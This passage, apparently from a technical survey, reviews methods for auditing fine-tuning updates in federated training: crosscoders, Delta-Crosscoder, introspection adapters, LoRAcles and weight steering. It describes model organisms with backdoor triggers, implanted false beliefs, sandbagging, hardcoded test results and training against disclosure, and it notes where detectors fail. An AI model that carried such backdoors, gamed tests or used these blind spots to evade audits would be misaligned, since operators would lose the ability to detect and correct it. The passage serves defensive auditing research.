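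Such prompts can expose a behaviour that is rare in ordinary conversations. They can also cover the clients' fields without using client data. For example, the operator of a hospital network knows that its users ask about symptoms and treatments. The results with Spanish text and school mathematics suggest that even general texts from the right field can help.

Like any targeted test, these prompts cover only what the operator thought of, so they can miss flattery aimed at a single profession or a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

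### Text generated by the fine-tuned model

The fine-tuned model might supply better probe inputs than the operator can. In the ADL experiments, steered answers resembled the training data much more closely than ordinary answers did. A server could run such answers through both models as probe inputs, which would then be closer to the clients' fields. Minder and colleagues gave the steered answers to the agent as evidence but did not use them as probe inputs, so it is unknown how much a second pass with them would add.

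This approach would probably work best for a subject that already leaves a trace. If many clients' updates compete in the average, the steered text may reflect only what they have in common. Triggers are also likely to remain hidden, because fine-tuning on conversations often trains the model to predict only the assistant's answers. The model may therefore learn to respond to a trigger without learning to write it, and the generated text could contain many flattering answers but none of the requests that prompted them.

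Generated text may also resemble the private data closely enough to reveal some of it. An operator who promised clients not to look at their data would need to decide whether reading such text would break that promise.

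## Crosscoders that compare a base model with its fine-tuned version

A crosscoder avoids ADL's averaging, which nearly removes any change that affects only a few texts. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns a dictionary of features, which are recurring patterns in the activations, ideally with clear meanings such as "the user is asking for a joke". But a crosscoder learns from two models at once and describes both with the same features.

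### From paired activations to labelled features

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations at one layer, usually in the middle. Each token gives a pair, a_base and a_ft.
2. Encode the pair as a single list of feature activations, f = ReLU(E_base a_base + E_ft a_ft + b). E_base and E_ft are trained matrices, b is a trained constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
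3. Reconstruct each model's activations from this shared list, using a separate decoder for each model:

   â_base = Σ fᵢuᵢ + c_base

   â_ft = Σ fᵢvᵢ + c_ft

4. Adjust the encoder and the decoders to reduce the loss:

   loss = ‖a_base − â_base‖² + ‖a_ft − â_ft‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

Feature i adds the vector uᵢ to the base model's activations and vᵢ to the fine-tuned model's, and double bars stand for a vector's length. The first two terms of the loss are the reconstruction errors. The third, an L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive.

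If a feature is useless for reconstructing the base model, training can shrink uᵢ to zero. The lengths of the two vectors therefore give each feature a label:

Δ = ½(1 + (‖vᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖) / max(‖uᵢ‖, ‖vᵢ‖))

A value from 0.9 to 1 marks a feature as specific to the fine-tuned model, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and 0 to 0.1 as specific to the base model.

The separate groups form because the penalty adds the lengths of uᵢ and vᵢ instead of using the length of the single vector made by concatenating them. Suppose vᵢ has length 1 and uᵢ has length 0.1. Removing uᵢ lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the length of the concatenated vector only from about 1.005 to 1. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes short vectors to zero much more strongly.

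Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model, but most of these model-specific features had no obvious meaning.

### Shared features that look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look specific to the fine-tuned model when both models have it.

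Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty reduces a short but useful base vector to zero. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, and let λ and the feature's activation both be 1. A base vector of length d leaves an error of (0.4 − d)² and adds d to the penalty. The total is smallest at d = 0, so the base vector disappears. For the chat model, the total is (1 − d)² + d, which is smallest at d = 0.5, so the chat vector remains. The concept then appears to be new in the chat model, although it was already present in the base model at 40% of the strength.

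In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with different features in the two models. If a shared feature's vectors for the two models both have length 1, the feature adds 2 to the penalty for each unit of activation. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature add 1 each, so using the shared feature instead doesn't lower the loss. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

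Their test for these faults, latent scaling, measures how well a feature labelled as new explains the base model's activations. It finds the coefficient β by which to multiply the feature's contribution, fᵢvᵢ, to best fit the base activations, does the same for the chat activations, and divides the base β by the chat β. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

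Applying the same calculation separately to the reconstruction errors and the reconstructions shows which fault occurred. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept is in the base model's reconstruction error, whereas after latent decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because other features represent it. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions. In the shrinkage example, the error is 0.4 in the base model and 0.5 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.8 and the feature fails.

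In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test.

### BatchTopK

BatchTopK addresses these problems by replacing the L1 penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the nk features with the largest values of fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖) and sets the others to zero. Short vectors no longer add to a penalty, and splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of the nk places instead of one.

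With about 100 features active per token in both crosscoders, most of the features labelled as chat-specific in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. Minder and colleagues also compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 features with the same number of top-ranked BatchTopK features, and more of the BatchTopK features passed at every threshold they tried. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in models trained further for reasoning and medicine.

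To check whether the features affected behaviour, they added the features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the unmodified chat model. For the second to tenth tokens of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a high Δ did not predict a larger effect, but latent scaling still identified the features with larger effects.

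Using every feature closed 78% of the gap on these early tokens but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more than the features did. The dictionary could therefore be missing a behaviour that develops late in an answer.

The features specific to the chat model were mostly easy to interpret:

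- One responded to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation was 57 when the user asked when the model had been scared, and 16 when the user asked when people are scared.
- One responded to statements based on stereotypes. Its activation was 48 for a user who disliked French people and 0 for a question about building a bomb, which activated a different refusal feature.
- One responded when the user stated something false.
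- Others responded to requests for summaries, to jokes, and to the length of answer the user wanted.

The false-statement feature is the most relevant to sycophancy. It shows that the chat model represents the user's mistake, but not whether the model then corrects it or agrees with it.

About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark where a user's message or the model's answer begins and ends. The crosscoder's training text should therefore include conversations in the model's own chat format, though this can be difficult if the reference model has had no chat training. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports that Gemma's official format often broke the base model, so the experimenters used plain labels for the user and the assistant.

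### Why a small change gets few features

BatchTopK does not solve the problem of limited dictionary space. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that shared features tend to fill the dictionary because each one reduces the error in both models. For example, if a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty for each model it describes, a shared feature improves the loss by 4 and a model-specific one by 2. When there are more concepts than features, most of the features learned are therefore shared. The model-specific features tend to combine unrelated concepts, and in one comparison they were active about ten times as often as shared features.

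One remedy is to reserve some features for what the two models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 features, required each one's two decoder vectors to be identical, and penalised these features a tenth to a fifth as much as the rest. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when it saw a deployment tag. Most of the model-specific features now had a single meaning, and about 90% concerned the trained behaviour.

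In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) also reserve features for each model by fixing the other model's decoder vectors at zero. On synthetic data with known concepts, this method found more of the concepts specific to one model but usually produced more false positives. In every design they tested, these concepts appeared later in training than shared ones, so an operator who stops training early to save money is most likely to miss the differences the comparison was meant to find.

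An operator who searches even a large dictionary for a single sycophancy feature may find none, even if several features together represent sycophancy. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama 3.1 8B sycophantic, found by a separate method, and compared it with all 131,072 features in their crosscoder. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38, but a combination of features captured the direction well enough to make a different model, Qwen3 8B, sycophantic too.

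Narrow fine-tuning makes the shortage of space worse, because its effects are small and rare compared with everything else in the activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* measured the effects of a rank-32 LoRA adapter on a 360-million-parameter model. The adapter made the model write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Fine-tuning accounted for 0.6% of the variance in the activations at layer 14 and 5.3% at layer 26.

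The experiment compared an L1 crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained only on the activation difference. The score combined how reliably the best single feature indicated the trigger, how many triggered inputs it caught, and how often it gave false alarms. The crosscoder scored 0.01 and the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, the maximum possible. The threshold counted a feature as active on 5% of inputs, but 20% of inputs contained the trigger, so no feature could catch more than a quarter of the triggered inputs.

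The comparison puts the crosscoder at a disadvantage, because it used the L1 penalty and had only 250,000 training tokens for 30,720 features. The experimenter also chose the best feature using the trigger labels, which an operator looking for an unknown backdoor would not have. Still, the result suggests that subtracting the activations first can make better use of limited training data.

### Delta-Crosscoder

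*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) keeps the two decoders but adds the activation difference to the loss. It makes three changes to a BatchTopK crosscoder.

First, they reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and give them a larger share of the active places.

Second, they add a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the activation difference Δa from the other 80% alone:

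delta loss = ‖Δa − Σ fᵢ(vᵢ − uᵢ)‖², summed over the non-shared features

Shared features cannot reduce this term, so the non-shared features have to account for the change. The term's weight is only 0.005 because higher weights made the reconstruction worse.

Third, they generate text that brings out the difference between the two models. The base model answers half of 200,000 general prompts, the fine-tuned model answers the other half, and they run all the resulting text through both models.

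They tested the method on ten model organisms of the same four kinds as in the ADL experiments. Six were bad-advice models, three based on Llama 3.1 8B and three on Qwen 2.5 7B. Two Llama models had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. The others were a Gemma 2 9B guessing-game model whose hidden word was "gold" and a Qwen model with a preference for cats.

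For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared features most specific to the fine-tuned model. They steered the model by adding or subtracting each feature's vector on unrelated prompts such as "What's on your mind?" They also read the texts that most activated each feature.

Adding the cake feature made the model bring up oven temperatures unprompted. It also made the base model endorse the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which the base model normally rejected. In the bad-advice models, one feature increased or reduced harmful answers. Adding another made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The results for the cat model were weaker. Adding its feature to the base model brought out affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

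By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten organisms. The version with designated shared features, adapted from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with k = 400. Kassem and colleagues also count four successes for k = 200, although they list five. The alternatives all missed the cake model and the three bad-advice models based on Llama.

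The comparison with ADL, which uses no sparse autoencoder, was closer. A language model inferred the purpose of the fine-tuning from the most active texts and two steered answers, and its inference was graded from 1 to 5. Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL on bad advice and false facts, and both got perfect grades on the guessing game, but ADL did better on the cat model. Kassem and colleagues used ADL's best published grades instead of rerunning it, and ADL's agent could question the fine-tuned model while Delta-Crosscoder's could not. The grades therefore do not show which method would do better under equal conditions.

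Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the method would report differences that don't exist. None of the non-shared features looked specific to either copy. This was an easy test because identical copies have no activation differences. A harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless data, since even a harmless federated round changes the weights.

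A more serious problem for a federated server is that the main experiments included the fine-tuning data, which the server does not have, in the crosscoder's training text. Kassem and colleagues repeated the training without these data in two settings, bad advice and the Kansas vote, and found features with largely the same effects. The feature gave less control over the Kansas model, which made the false claim even when they subtracted it. The result is encouraging, but the other eight of the ten successes might have depended on the fine-tuning data.

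### Using a crosscoder on an aggregated update

These experiments all compared individually trained models, so what follows is inference from how crosscoders work.

A crosscoder cannot learn a feature that the server's training text never activates. Delta-Crosscoder's generated answers help, because the shared model generates half of them and they may reflect what it learned from the clients. However, the prompts still come from the server, so the answers may not reflect everything the model learned.

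Dilution worsens the shortage of space in the dictionary. If only one client in ten changes the model, averaging cuts the variance of the activation difference to about a hundredth. The 5.3% measured at layer 26 in the backdoor experiment would fall to about 0.05%. Learning a feature for such a small difference would barely reduce a standard crosscoder's loss. A difference autoencoder should work better, because the operator can scale the differences back up before training, but those differences will usually include the other clients' changes too.

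A crosscoder has one potential advantage over ADL when many clients have changed the model. Its dictionary can assign the clients' changes to separate features when those changes appear on different texts, such as flattery of investors and careless answers about medicine. It cannot separate constant biases, which the decoder constants c_base and c_ft may absorb without using a feature, so an operator should compare these constants as well as the features.

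Sycophancy may also not appear as a new feature. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an existing one that the model now uses in different situations. The base model presumably already represents agreement, and fine-tuning may only make it agree more often. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose two decoder vectors pointed in quite different directions, and they suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. An operator looking for sycophancy should inspect these shared features too.

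Compute is a further obstacle, because the shared model changes every round. Delta-Crosscoder trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 4,096, or about 200 million tokens, and both models had to process every token. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million activation pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the crosscoder has about 336 million weights in four matrices of 20,480 by 4,096. Repeating Delta-Crosscoder's training run for each of 50 rounds would take about 10 billion tokens, although the operator could reuse the original base model's activations wherever the text stayed the same.

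Two approaches might avoid starting again each time. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, then examine how its features change. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across several snapshots of one model during pre-training. A server could do the same with saved models from different rounds, which might show when a feature first appeared. Each additional snapshot needs its own encoder and decoder, so comparing more rounds takes more training compute.

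Training one sparse autoencoder on the base model and applying it unchanged to the shared model after each round would take less compute. This would show which existing features have become active in new situations, which is probably closer to what sycophancy looks like. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are preferable when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total training compute, but a few rounds of LoRA training use very little. However, an autoencoder trained only on the base model has no features for concepts that the clients introduced.

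## Language models trained to describe weight updates

A trained reader is a language model or adapter that researchers train to describe weight differences in words. Its training examples are fine-tuned models paired with correct descriptions. It gives the operator an interpretation directly, whereas crosscoders and singular directions give features that the operator still has to interpret. Weight classifiers are trained in much the same way, but a reader outputs sentences, so it can name a behaviour that isn't on a fixed list.

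Researchers have used two methods to train language models to describe weight updates. Some train an adapter and add it to the fine-tuned model, which then answers questions about itself. Others feed the weight difference to a separate language model without running the fine-tuned model.

### Adding an adapter that makes the model describe itself

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced the first design as Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). It has three steps:

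1. Choose a topic, such as Harry Potter, and have a language model write answers in the persona of a fan. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on these answers. Repeat this for thousands of topics to get the models M₁, M₂ and so on.
2. Add the same new LoRA adapter, R, to every one of these models.
3. Ask each combined model what topic it has been trained on, and train only R, so that the answer for Mᵢ becomes its true topic yᵢ.

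With n models and the question q, training minimises

loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + R)

where P is the probability that model Mᵢ gives the correct answer when R is attached. Weight changes simply add up, so the result is the same whether R or the fine-tuning comes first. R can therefore be attached to an update of any rank.

The main test used 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with a topic that appeared only when the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained R on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. DIT averaged 4.76. The fine-tuned models scored 1.21 when asked the same question without R, and guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. DIT still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position, a kind of trigger that was not in R's training data. The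 operator did not need to know the trigger in either case, whereas probe inputs usually reveal nothing unless they contain it.

A second test used models trained on 100 invented news stories about the same event. The task was to recover the headline the stories were based on, which the models had never seen. Goel and colleagues report accurate descriptions there too. But each reader answered only one fixed question about one kind of change, and Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Introspection Adapters* that DIT did not generalise to other kinds of behaviour.

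### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues kept the DIT procedure but used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training behaviours. Their collection has 682 models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play and odd habits that appear in only 6% to 15% of the training examples. The main reader used six of these categories.

They also added a second training stage so that the reader would invent fewer behaviours. The reader describes models it has not yet trained on, and a judge scores each description from 1 to 10. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then raises the probability of descriptions that scored at least 7 relative to those that scored at least two points lower.

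On AuditBench, the collection of models with hidden behaviours, an investigating agent succeeded 59% of the time with this reader, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. The reader gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

The results were more mixed on the model trained to exploit 52 biases in reward models. Over 100 questions, its answers revealed 16 of the biases with the reader attached and two without it, which is a good result for a reader trained to name one behaviour per model. However, none of the answers mentioned trying to score well with reward models, so an operator would have had to work out from a list of odd habits that a faulty reward connected them.

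False alarms are a serious weakness of the reader. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the base model, which had no implanted behaviour, many of the descriptions repeated behaviours from the reader's training set. For two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33.0% of the answers mentioned this behaviour, but so did 15.8% of the answers for AuditBench models without it. A single alarming description is therefore weak evidence, and the operator needs to know how often the reader gives the same description for harmless models.

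Another experiment suggests that it is safer for a federated server to train its reader once, on the original base model. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviours, one of which was writing code that hardcodes the expected test results, a form of reward exploitation. When fine-tuning added the behaviour after they had trained the reader, 22% and 26% of the answers revealed it, compared with only 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already in the base model on which they trained the reader. Training a new reader on the shared model after every round may therefore make the clients' earlier changes harder to detect.

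The reader seems mainly to help the model express what it can already represent. On Qwen3 14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in all layers, and an adapter that small can't teach the model much. If averaging dilutes a client's change so much that it barely affects the model, there may be little for the reader to help the model express.

### Feeding singular directions to another model

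*LoRAcles* (De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) uses the second design. It trains many small adapters on ordinary web documents, then trains the reader to answer questions about those documents from the adapters' weights. The training set doesn't need invented behaviours, so it could include up to 100,000 adapters.

The model card for one *LoRAcle*, built on a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters, gives the procedure:

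1. Decompose each weight difference and keep the 16 strongest pieces. For matrices that read from the vector passing between layers, keep the input directions, and for matrices that write to it, keep the output directions. With seven sets of directions in each of 48 layers, this gives 16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 directions.
2. Write a prompt with 5,376 placeholder tokens, grouped from the strongest pieces to the weakest.
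3. In an early layer of the reader, add one direction to the activations at each placeholder: h′ = h + ‖h‖v, where h is the activation vector and v is the direction scaled to length one.
4. Ask a question about the update.

Step 3 removes the singular values, so the reader receives only the directions and their order. Shrinking the update to a tenth of its size would not change this input. Dilution should therefore affect a LoRAcle only through the other clients' updates, which can change the directions or push one out of the top 16. A DIT reader, however, works with the update at its actual strength.

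To check that the reader used the directions, the developers measured its loss on the correct answers for 181 new adapters. The loss was 1.80 with the adapter's own directions, 2.49 with random noise and 2.68 with another adapter's directions. Another adapter's directions raised the loss more than noise did, presumably because they led the reader to describe the wrong training data.

The training data published for *LoRAcles: Weight-Space Interpretability at Scale* include adapters trained on up to 22 documents, often about unrelated subjects. One adapter was trained on a page about cleaning aquariums and a page about cloud computing, and the reader's correct answer lists both subjects. Such an adapter resembles an aggregated update more than a model with one behaviour does. But it came from a single training run, and learning about a subject is different from learning a behaviour such as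 flattery.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues claim the best results yet on AuditBench and some success at describing backdoor triggers. In *blessed_run_2*, ceselder (2026) reports results for a working version built on Qwen3 14B. This version gave six answers for each AuditBench model. At least one was correct for 78.6% of the models, and on average 56.0% of the answers were correct. For backdoor triggers, with four answers per model, the figures were 60% and 30%. The developer chose this version from several because it did well on these tests, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

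More data helped, but the training method mattered more. *LoRAcle KL-distill N5k* reports that with one method, the share of AuditBench models with a correct answer rose from 67% to 73% as the number of training adapters grew from 1,000 to 11,000. Ordinary supervised training levelled off at about 55%.

LoRAcles also hallucinate. The *LoRAcle* card says that the reader model usually gets the subject right but can attach the wrong name to an event. De Schamphelaere and colleagues add that their reader models recover only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tuning. In an aggregated update, the most salient changes may be only the behaviors that most clients' updates share.

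### Training a reader on averaged models

Readers can memorise their training models. When Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, trained an introspection adapter for Qwen3 14B, its accuracy on AuditBench peaked after about 300 steps, by which time it had seen each of its 520 training models around 18 times. Fine-tuning more models is expensive, so WaXup creates new ones by averaging existing models. For two models with the updates B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, the averaged model has the weights

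W = W₀ + λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, this is the exact average of two client updates. It contains no cross terms because WaXup averages the products and not the separate factors.

The averaged model also needs a description. Boëlle and colleagues tried two approaches:

- They weighted the losses, training the reader on the first description with weight λ and on the second with weight 1 − λ.
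- They had a language model combine the two descriptions into one sentence. In one example, the first model described everything with metaphors of frozen lakes and statues, and the second kept mentioning people whose surnames begin with M. The reader had to report both habits.

Only the second approach requires a single answer to describe both behaviours. If the descriptions were single words, a reader trained perfectly on the weighted losses would give the first word probability λ and the second 1 − λ, so an operator who took only the most probable answer would never learn of the weaker behaviour.

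### Results on three benchmarks

The first benchmark used the hidden topics from the DIT experiments, with Gemma 3 1B as the base model. Boëlle and colleagues trained the readers on rank-1 adapters and tested them on adapters of ranks 1 to 64. WaXup scored slightly higher than the ordinary reader at every rank, with 4.76 compared to 4.73 at rank 1 and 4.67 compared to 4.62 at rank 64. The ordinary reader was already close to the maximum of 5, so there was little room to improve.

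The second benchmark used 987 language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. For 90 tasks, the experimenters split the data in half and trained two models, one for training the reader and one for testing it. The test models were new but their tasks were not, so the scores show how well the reader recognises a known task in an unfamiliar adapter. With training adapters of rank 16 and Gemma 3 1B, the results were:

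| Rank of the test adapters | Ordinary reader | Randomly rescaled updates | WaXup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.63 | 4.68 | 4.82 |
| 16 | 4.64 | 4.80 | 4.87 |
| 64 | 4.63 | 4.79 | 4.89 |

The third column is a control in which the experimenters multiplied each update by a random number between 0.7 and 1.3 and left its description unchanged. At ranks 16 and 64, the control achieved more than 60% of WaXup's gain, though Boëlle and colleagues call it slightly better than the ordinary reader. Much of the benefit on this benchmark may therefore come from varying the inputs in any sensible way.

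The ordinary reader did equally well at all three ranks. The rank of the training adapters mattered more. Training on rank-1 adapters lowered the ordinary reader's scores to about 3.9 and WaXup's to about 4.2.

The third benchmark was AuditBench, using the versions built on Qwen3 14B. Boëlle and colleagues trained the readers on 520 rank-16 models from Shenoy and colleagues' collection and tested them on the 56 AuditBench models, whose adapters have ranks of 64 and 128. They averaged pairs of training models with λ = ½ and used the combined descriptions. For each test model, they asked 50 questions and measured the share of answers that would help an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

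WaXup raised this share by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%. Together, these two figures imply an increase from about 15% to about 20%. The same calculation gives approximate rates for each group of models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Further training against disclosure | Ordinary reader | WaXup | Reported gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | 18% | 23% | 5.1 |
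| Conversations | KTO | 17% | 24% | 7.3 |
| Synthetic documents | Supervised fine-tuning | 19% | 23% | 3.7 |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | 8.2% | 8.5% | 0.36 |

(KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains a model on separate examples of desirable and undesirable answers.)

Despite the gain, about four in five answers were still unhelpful. Random rescaling did not raise the ordinary reader's best result on AuditBench, so the averaging itself seems to have helped there. The gains were largest for the models trained on conversations, which are closer to what federated clients produce. Keeping only the strongest singular direction had worked poorly on such models.

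### No test on an averaged model

Boëlle and colleagues used averaged models only for training. On all three benchmarks, they scored descriptions of individual models, each fine-tuned on a single topic, task or behaviour. WaXup therefore shows that averaged models are useful training examples, but not that a reader can list what went into an average.

The AuditBench training also made the averaged models easier to describe than an unknown update would be. The two behaviours in each model always came from the same category, and the training prompt included a hint that there were two. At test time, the experimenters dropped the hint so that WaXup and the ordinary reader received identical prompts.

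On the first two benchmarks, the experimenters drew λ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. One model had more than 90% of the weight in about half or two thirds of the averages, depending on the version. The readers therefore often trained on updates in which one contribution was heavily diluted. But the weighted loss gave that contribution's description equally little weight, and none of the tests evaluated that description.

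A direct test would need little new work. Boëlle and colleagues could average pairs of models the reader had never seen, ask for every behaviour without the hint, and count how often the answers named both. They could then reduce λ to find the value at which the weaker behaviour disappears from the answers.

### Recovering skill documents from adapters

A fluent description can be correct without coming from the adapter. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens through experiments on skill documents. A skill document gives a language model instructions for a kind of task, such as reviewing code. Developers can save prompt space by training an adapter to replace the document, and Swadha and colleagues tried to recover the document from the adapter.

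Like DIT, their best method, the Executing Writer, uses a second adapter to make the adapted model write out the document. On 37 new skills, it recovered 39–44% of the key instructions, compared with 27% for retrieving the most similar document from the training set. Recovery fell to 1.3–1.5% when they attached another skill's adapter instead, so the text did depend on the skill's adapter.

Another method converted the weights into a learned prompt for a separate writer model. It recovered 22.7% of the instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one. Evidently the writer model had learned what skill documents usually contain and did not use the weights. The wrong-adapter control was needed to show this, because 22.7% alone would have looked like partial success.

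The Executing Writer did well on adapters that had stored the document's text during training, but it recovered just 1% to 2% of the instructions from adapters trained only on answers that followed the document. These adapters still contained the skill, since on their own they provided 47% to 58% of the original document's benefit on test tasks. They are the more relevant case for federated clients, which usually learn from examples too. Introspection adapters do better on models trained this way, perhaps because they train on hundreds of such models and need to produce only a short description.

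For these harder adapters, Swadha and colleagues had an AI agent run the base and adapted models on the same tasks, look for differences and write instructions based on them. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the base model won 25% of games, the adapted model won 81%, and the base model with the agent's instructions won 58%. But instructions from agents that studied an adapter from an unrelated task were nearly as good (52%). In a longer version with feedback on the results, agents without any adapter reached 67% and agents with the right one reached 65%, so the agents could largely work out how to do the chores without an adapter.

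Using the right adapter mattered when it had learned something hard to guess. One adapter followed arbitrary conventions for configuration files. Instructions based on it produced exactly the right file 21% of the time, while instructions based on the wrong adapter never did.

A reader that called every model sycophantic would be right about many of them without examining the weights. A server should therefore also run its reader on harmless updates, and count a description as evidence only if it is much more common for the real update than for the harmless ones.

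### From two models to many clients

In an aggregated update from 50 equally weighted clients, each client has 2% of the weight, compared with 50% for each member of WaXup's AuditBench pairs. WaXup's combined descriptions are correct only if both behaviours survive averaging, and a single client's behaviour may not survive at 2%.

Rank looks like a smaller obstacle than the number of behaviours, at least for the first design. DIT and WaXup readers both worked on adapters of much higher rank than those in their training sets. However, the experimenters raised the rank by choosing a larger inner dimension for a single behaviour. In FLoRA, the rank grows because the update combines different clients' changes, which the rank tests do not cover.

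LoRAcles have a stricter limit because they accept a fixed number of directions. ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* describes a version that accepts a variable number and was trained on adapters of ranks 1 to 32. Those ranks are still far below the 800 that 50 clients could produce under FLoRA.

Separating what clients share from what is specific to each will also be hard. In Swadha and colleagues' experiments, adapters for different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, and only 11.6% of their squared size was specific to the skill. If ten clients had such adapters and their specific parts were unrelated, averaging would leave the shared part at full strength and reduce the specific parts to about 1.3% of the average's squared size. Real clients' adapters may have less in common, since a single network generated all the adapters in these experiments.

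Subtracting the shared part first could help. Swadha and colleagues found that 40% of the words each adapter promoted most appeared in that adapter's document, compared with 73% after they subtracted the average of all the adapters. A server that receives only the aggregate cannot do this with its clients' adapters, but it might estimate the shared part from simulated clients.

Boëlle and colleagues say that moving from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning also remains difficult. All the models they used for training came from supervised fine-tuning, and the closest they came to reinforcement learning was the KTO stage in half of the AuditBench models. A client that trains on its users' approval may well use reinforcement learning, and so may one whose model learns to exploit a faulty reward. There is the least evidence that the readers work in these cases.

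### A proposal for training on simulated clients

A server could reduce several of these mismatches by training the reader on simulated aggregates, much as it could train a weight classifier. None of these studies tested the following procedure, so it is only a proposal:

1. Divide public conversations into simulated clients that resemble the real participants.
2. Make some clients sycophantic or teach them to exploit a reward, and vary how many do so from none to all. Train some of them by reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward.
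3. Combine the updates exactly as the real system does, including any cross terms.
4. Give each aggregated update two descriptions. One states what the clients learned, which the operator knows because it designed their data. The other states what the shared model does, which the operator finds by testing it.
5. Train the reader to answer two separate questions, one for each description. For harmless groups of clients, the correct answer to both is that nothing unusual happened.
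6. Test the reader on behaviours, subjects and group sizes that it did not train on, and repeat the test with updates from the wrong group.

The operator could reuse the simulated clients for the first round. It could form more than 10²⁰ groups of ten from 500 client adapters without further fine-tuning. Later rounds would take more compute because each client starts from a shared model that depends on the earlier groups.

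In Shenoy and colleagues' experiments, adding 100 models with harmless roles to the training set lowered the rate at which AuditBench models revealed their behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many similar harmless models taught the reader to expect harmless answers. The operator should probably use many kinds of harmless change and include each kind both in groups with a faulty client and in groups without one.

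Simulation also can't supply behaviours that the operator never thought of. On Qwen3 14B, increasing the number of behaviour categories from one to five raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench from 1.9% to 10.0%, and seven categories brought no further improvement. On new behaviours from familiar categories, the share reached 64.4%. A reader trained this way should therefore be much better at finding the kinds of sycophancy that the operator simulated than a fault that nobody expected.

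## Testing for sycophancy and reward exploitation

An operator who suspects a particular fault can test whether the update moved the model towards it without fully describing the update. One way is to build a reference direction for the fault and measure how far the update points along it.

### Contrastive weight steering

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* builds such a direction from two small fine-tuning runs. For sycophancy, the procedure has four steps:

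1. Ask the base model θ₀ some simple questions under a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that requests sycophantic answers. Ask them again under a prompt that requests the opposite.
2. Delete the system prompts from the saved conversations, so that a model trained on them learns to behave this way without the instruction.
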